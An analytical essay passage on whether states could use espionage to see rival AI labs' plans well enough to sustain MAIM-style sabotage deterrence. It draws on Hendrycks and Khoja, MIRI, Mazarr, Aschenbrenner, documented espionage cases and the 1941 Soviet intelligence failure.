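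Those months would help only if the rival recognised when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a lab can automate its research gradually without ever crossing an obvious line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. That example supports the claim that vague threats can work, but a blackout is much easier to notice than a lab gradually shifting work from people to machines.

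Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that states will use the threat of sabotage to win inspections instead of relying on spies alone. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it would need inspections to detect it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could begin with espionage and sabotage and add verification later. Early, limited sabotage could itself show a rival that it had gone too far. This would make the argument less circular, but the first acts of sabotage would rest on the worst information.

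In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's AI progress being reliable enough to justify starting a war. He also fears, quoting an earlier warning by two RAND colleagues, that each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". He would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their societies harder to harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also propose resilience as a way of deterring conflict. But Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, both governments would have less information about each other's AI projects.

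Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply to these doubts is that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, and it is a reason to want better visibility, but it doesn't show that a state would have it when it mattered.

### Aschenbrenner's warning

Leopold Aschenbrenner made nearly the opposite complaint in *Situational Awareness* (2024), that China could already see far too much. He argued that leading American labs treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing their most important secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. He worried mainly about algorithmic secrets and model weights. He thought protecting them would take isolated data centres, secure rooms and strict vetting, which private companies couldn't manage without the government.

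His remedy would make MAIM harder to sustain, because he wanted to preserve an American lead by shutting China out, and a threat of sabotage works better if China can see what American labs are doing. Delaney notes that, for this reason, people who prefer MAIM to an American race might advise labs against aiming for security level 5, the top of RAND's scale. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about *Superintelligence Strategy*, objected that both works present what their authors want as inevitable.

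Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if a state hardened its AI projects and rejected demands for transparency, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. The cases of Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan suggest a more ordinary reason for such protection. A lab that restricts its files because an engineer copied them, or sweeps its meeting rooms because someone hid a recorder in one, might look to a foreign government as if it were preparing for a confrontation.

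Events since 2024 have supported part of Aschenbrenner's claim. Going by their reported security ratings, OpenAI and Anthropic still could not keep out a determined state, and the government-grade protection he wanted has not arrived.

The claim that China already has the secrets is harder to support. A judge overturned Ding's convictions for economic espionage, and no public case has established that the Chinese state took a frontier model's weights. The distillation campaigns that American labs describe are mild evidence against the claim, because a Chinese company with a copy of Claude's weights would have little need to send it millions of questions through false accounts. Still, the Chinese government might have secrets that it does not share with companies, and Aschenbrenner's argument was mostly about what it could take.

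### From a report to a decision

An intelligence service that bugs a conference room gets hours of talk, most of it irrelevant to a foreign government. Executives float ideas they later drop, argue for positions they don't hold, and boast. A recording of five people debating whether to offer their best model to the military doesn't show that they will. They might decide a week later by telephone, or put the question off for a year. MIRI makes a similar point, that using espionage to read foreign developers' views adds more doubt to an already uncertain picture.

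A single report from a fairly reliable source may not be enough to make a hostile plan likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that a lab's leaders plan to use AI against the analysts' country. If the plan exists, their source will report it 80 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, the source will still report one 10 per cent of the time, after mistaking a debate for a decision. After one report, the chance that the plan is real is about 30 per cent, so a leader who ordered sabotage at that point would be wrong about seven times in ten. A second report from an unconnected source of the same quality raises the chance to about 77 per cent.

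Analysts also have to persuade others that their intelligence is right. On 18 December 1940 Hitler ordered his forces to prepare to invade the Soviet Union. Within two weeks Soviet military intelligence had a report from Berlin that he had given the order and that war would come in March. March passed without an attack. Hitler's order had set mid-May as the deadline for preparations, and he later postponed the invasion until 22 June, so even otherwise accurate sources kept giving wrong dates. Meanwhile, Germany spread the story that its troops in the east were there to mislead Britain.

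Stalin thought Hitler would not attack him before defeating Britain, and he suspected the British of trying to drag him into the war. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, advised him to treat reports that war would begin that spring as British or perhaps German disinformation. On 17 June, five days before the invasion, a source in the German air force reported that preparations for the attack were complete. Stalin wrote on the report that the man was a "disinformer", not a source.

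Soviet intelligence learned of the plan within two weeks but got its timing wrong for months, which made the rest of its reporting easier to dismiss. An AI plan might cause the same confusion even if nobody intends it, because a plan that depends on a research result is delayed whenever the result is late. Chinese leaders might also disbelieve a stolen plan because they doubt the technology. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible will probably read a stolen plan to use it as a sales pitch.

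Frightened leaders can read too much into intelligence. If a government already believed that a lab was about to give a rival country permanent dominance, it might treat a fragment of recorded conversation as proof. The same recording could lead one government to do nothing and another to attack.

### What the labs tell everyone

A foreign government can learn much about the labs' aims by reading what they publish. Arnold notes that all the major American labs have named human-level AI or superintelligence as their goal, while China's leading labs tie theirs to the national ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make better ones. They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the prospect of doing a decade's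 research in a year or a month.

A rival could reasonably conclude from such statements that American labs intend to automate their research and expect a lead to matter, but it could not conclude that anyone plans to use the lead against it. Executives also make these predictions to investors, customers and officials whose support they want, so a cautious analyst would discount them, perhaps too much.

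People who leave a lab can say more than its executives do. Aschenbrenner published his warning after OpenAI dismissed him, and Jacob Coxon, who claimed that both OpenAI and Anthropic already employed Chinese spies, spoke publicly after resigning. Departing researchers usually talk about safety, security or the pace of work, which they knew first-hand. Few would have attended the meetings where leaders discussed governments, and those who leave in protest may describe their former employer's aims in the worst light. A foreign intelligence service could still use their accounts to check what a secret source tells it, at no risk to the source.

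The labs' safety frameworks come closest to published plans. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, ties stronger safeguards to what its models can do, so a rival can read which abilities the company considers dangerous enough to change its behaviour, which helps in judging timing. But the policy concerns risk, and a company could follow it fully while planning to use its lead in ways the policy doesn't mention. Anthropic has also revised the policy repeatedly and redacted parts of its August 2026 risk report, so even a public plan can be outdated or incomplete.

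### The premises against the documented cases

No espionage case tests whether automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, but the cases are more relevant to how long a lead would last. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could stay close behind by stealing the leader's model, and the labs' complaints about distillation suggest that competitors already use this cheaper method to narrow the gap. But Delaney also argues that China might lack the computing power to compete even with the same model, so theft would shorten a lead without necessarily ending it.

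Little evidence so far supports the claim that rivals would treat such a project as a threat to their survival. In almost all the documented cases, someone was trying to acquire technology to benefit a company, their own career or possibly a state. In none did a state sabotage a rival's AI project to slow it down. MIRI asked in 2025 why nobody was already making such threats, apart from export controls. Successful sabotage might look like an ordinary technical failure, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A simpler explanation is that no government yet believes a rival is close enough.

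The record is much stronger evidence that a state could get inside a lab than that it would understand what it found. Ding copied files for almost a year, the hackers at NXP had access to employees' email for more than two years, and prosecutors say Alfozan recorded OpenAI meetings for weeks. None of these cases shows that a foreign government learned a lab's plan, let alone its date. The evidence is also one-sided. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American labs have been careless and China watches its own citizens closely. MAIM requires rivals to see each other's plans, but an American intelligence service that was caught off guard by DeepSeek's public release may not be able to see China's.

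Hackers who can copy a company's files can often damage them too, but the known intruders did not try. In war games that MIRI describes, covert sabotage repeatedly slowed both countries without halting either. Such exercises reflect their players' assumptions, but they are the only evidence involving AI projects on whether sabotage could stop one.

The last step, in which the leading state holds back, requires that state to know its rival is watching. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's missiles, so both could count on being seen. Arnold thinks it is an open question whether either country would accept the other's spies in the same way. If a government learned a lab's plan from a hidden recorder and threatened the lab, the lab would search its rooms and change the plan. If the government kept quiet to protect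 the recorder, the lab's leaders would have no new reason to hold back.
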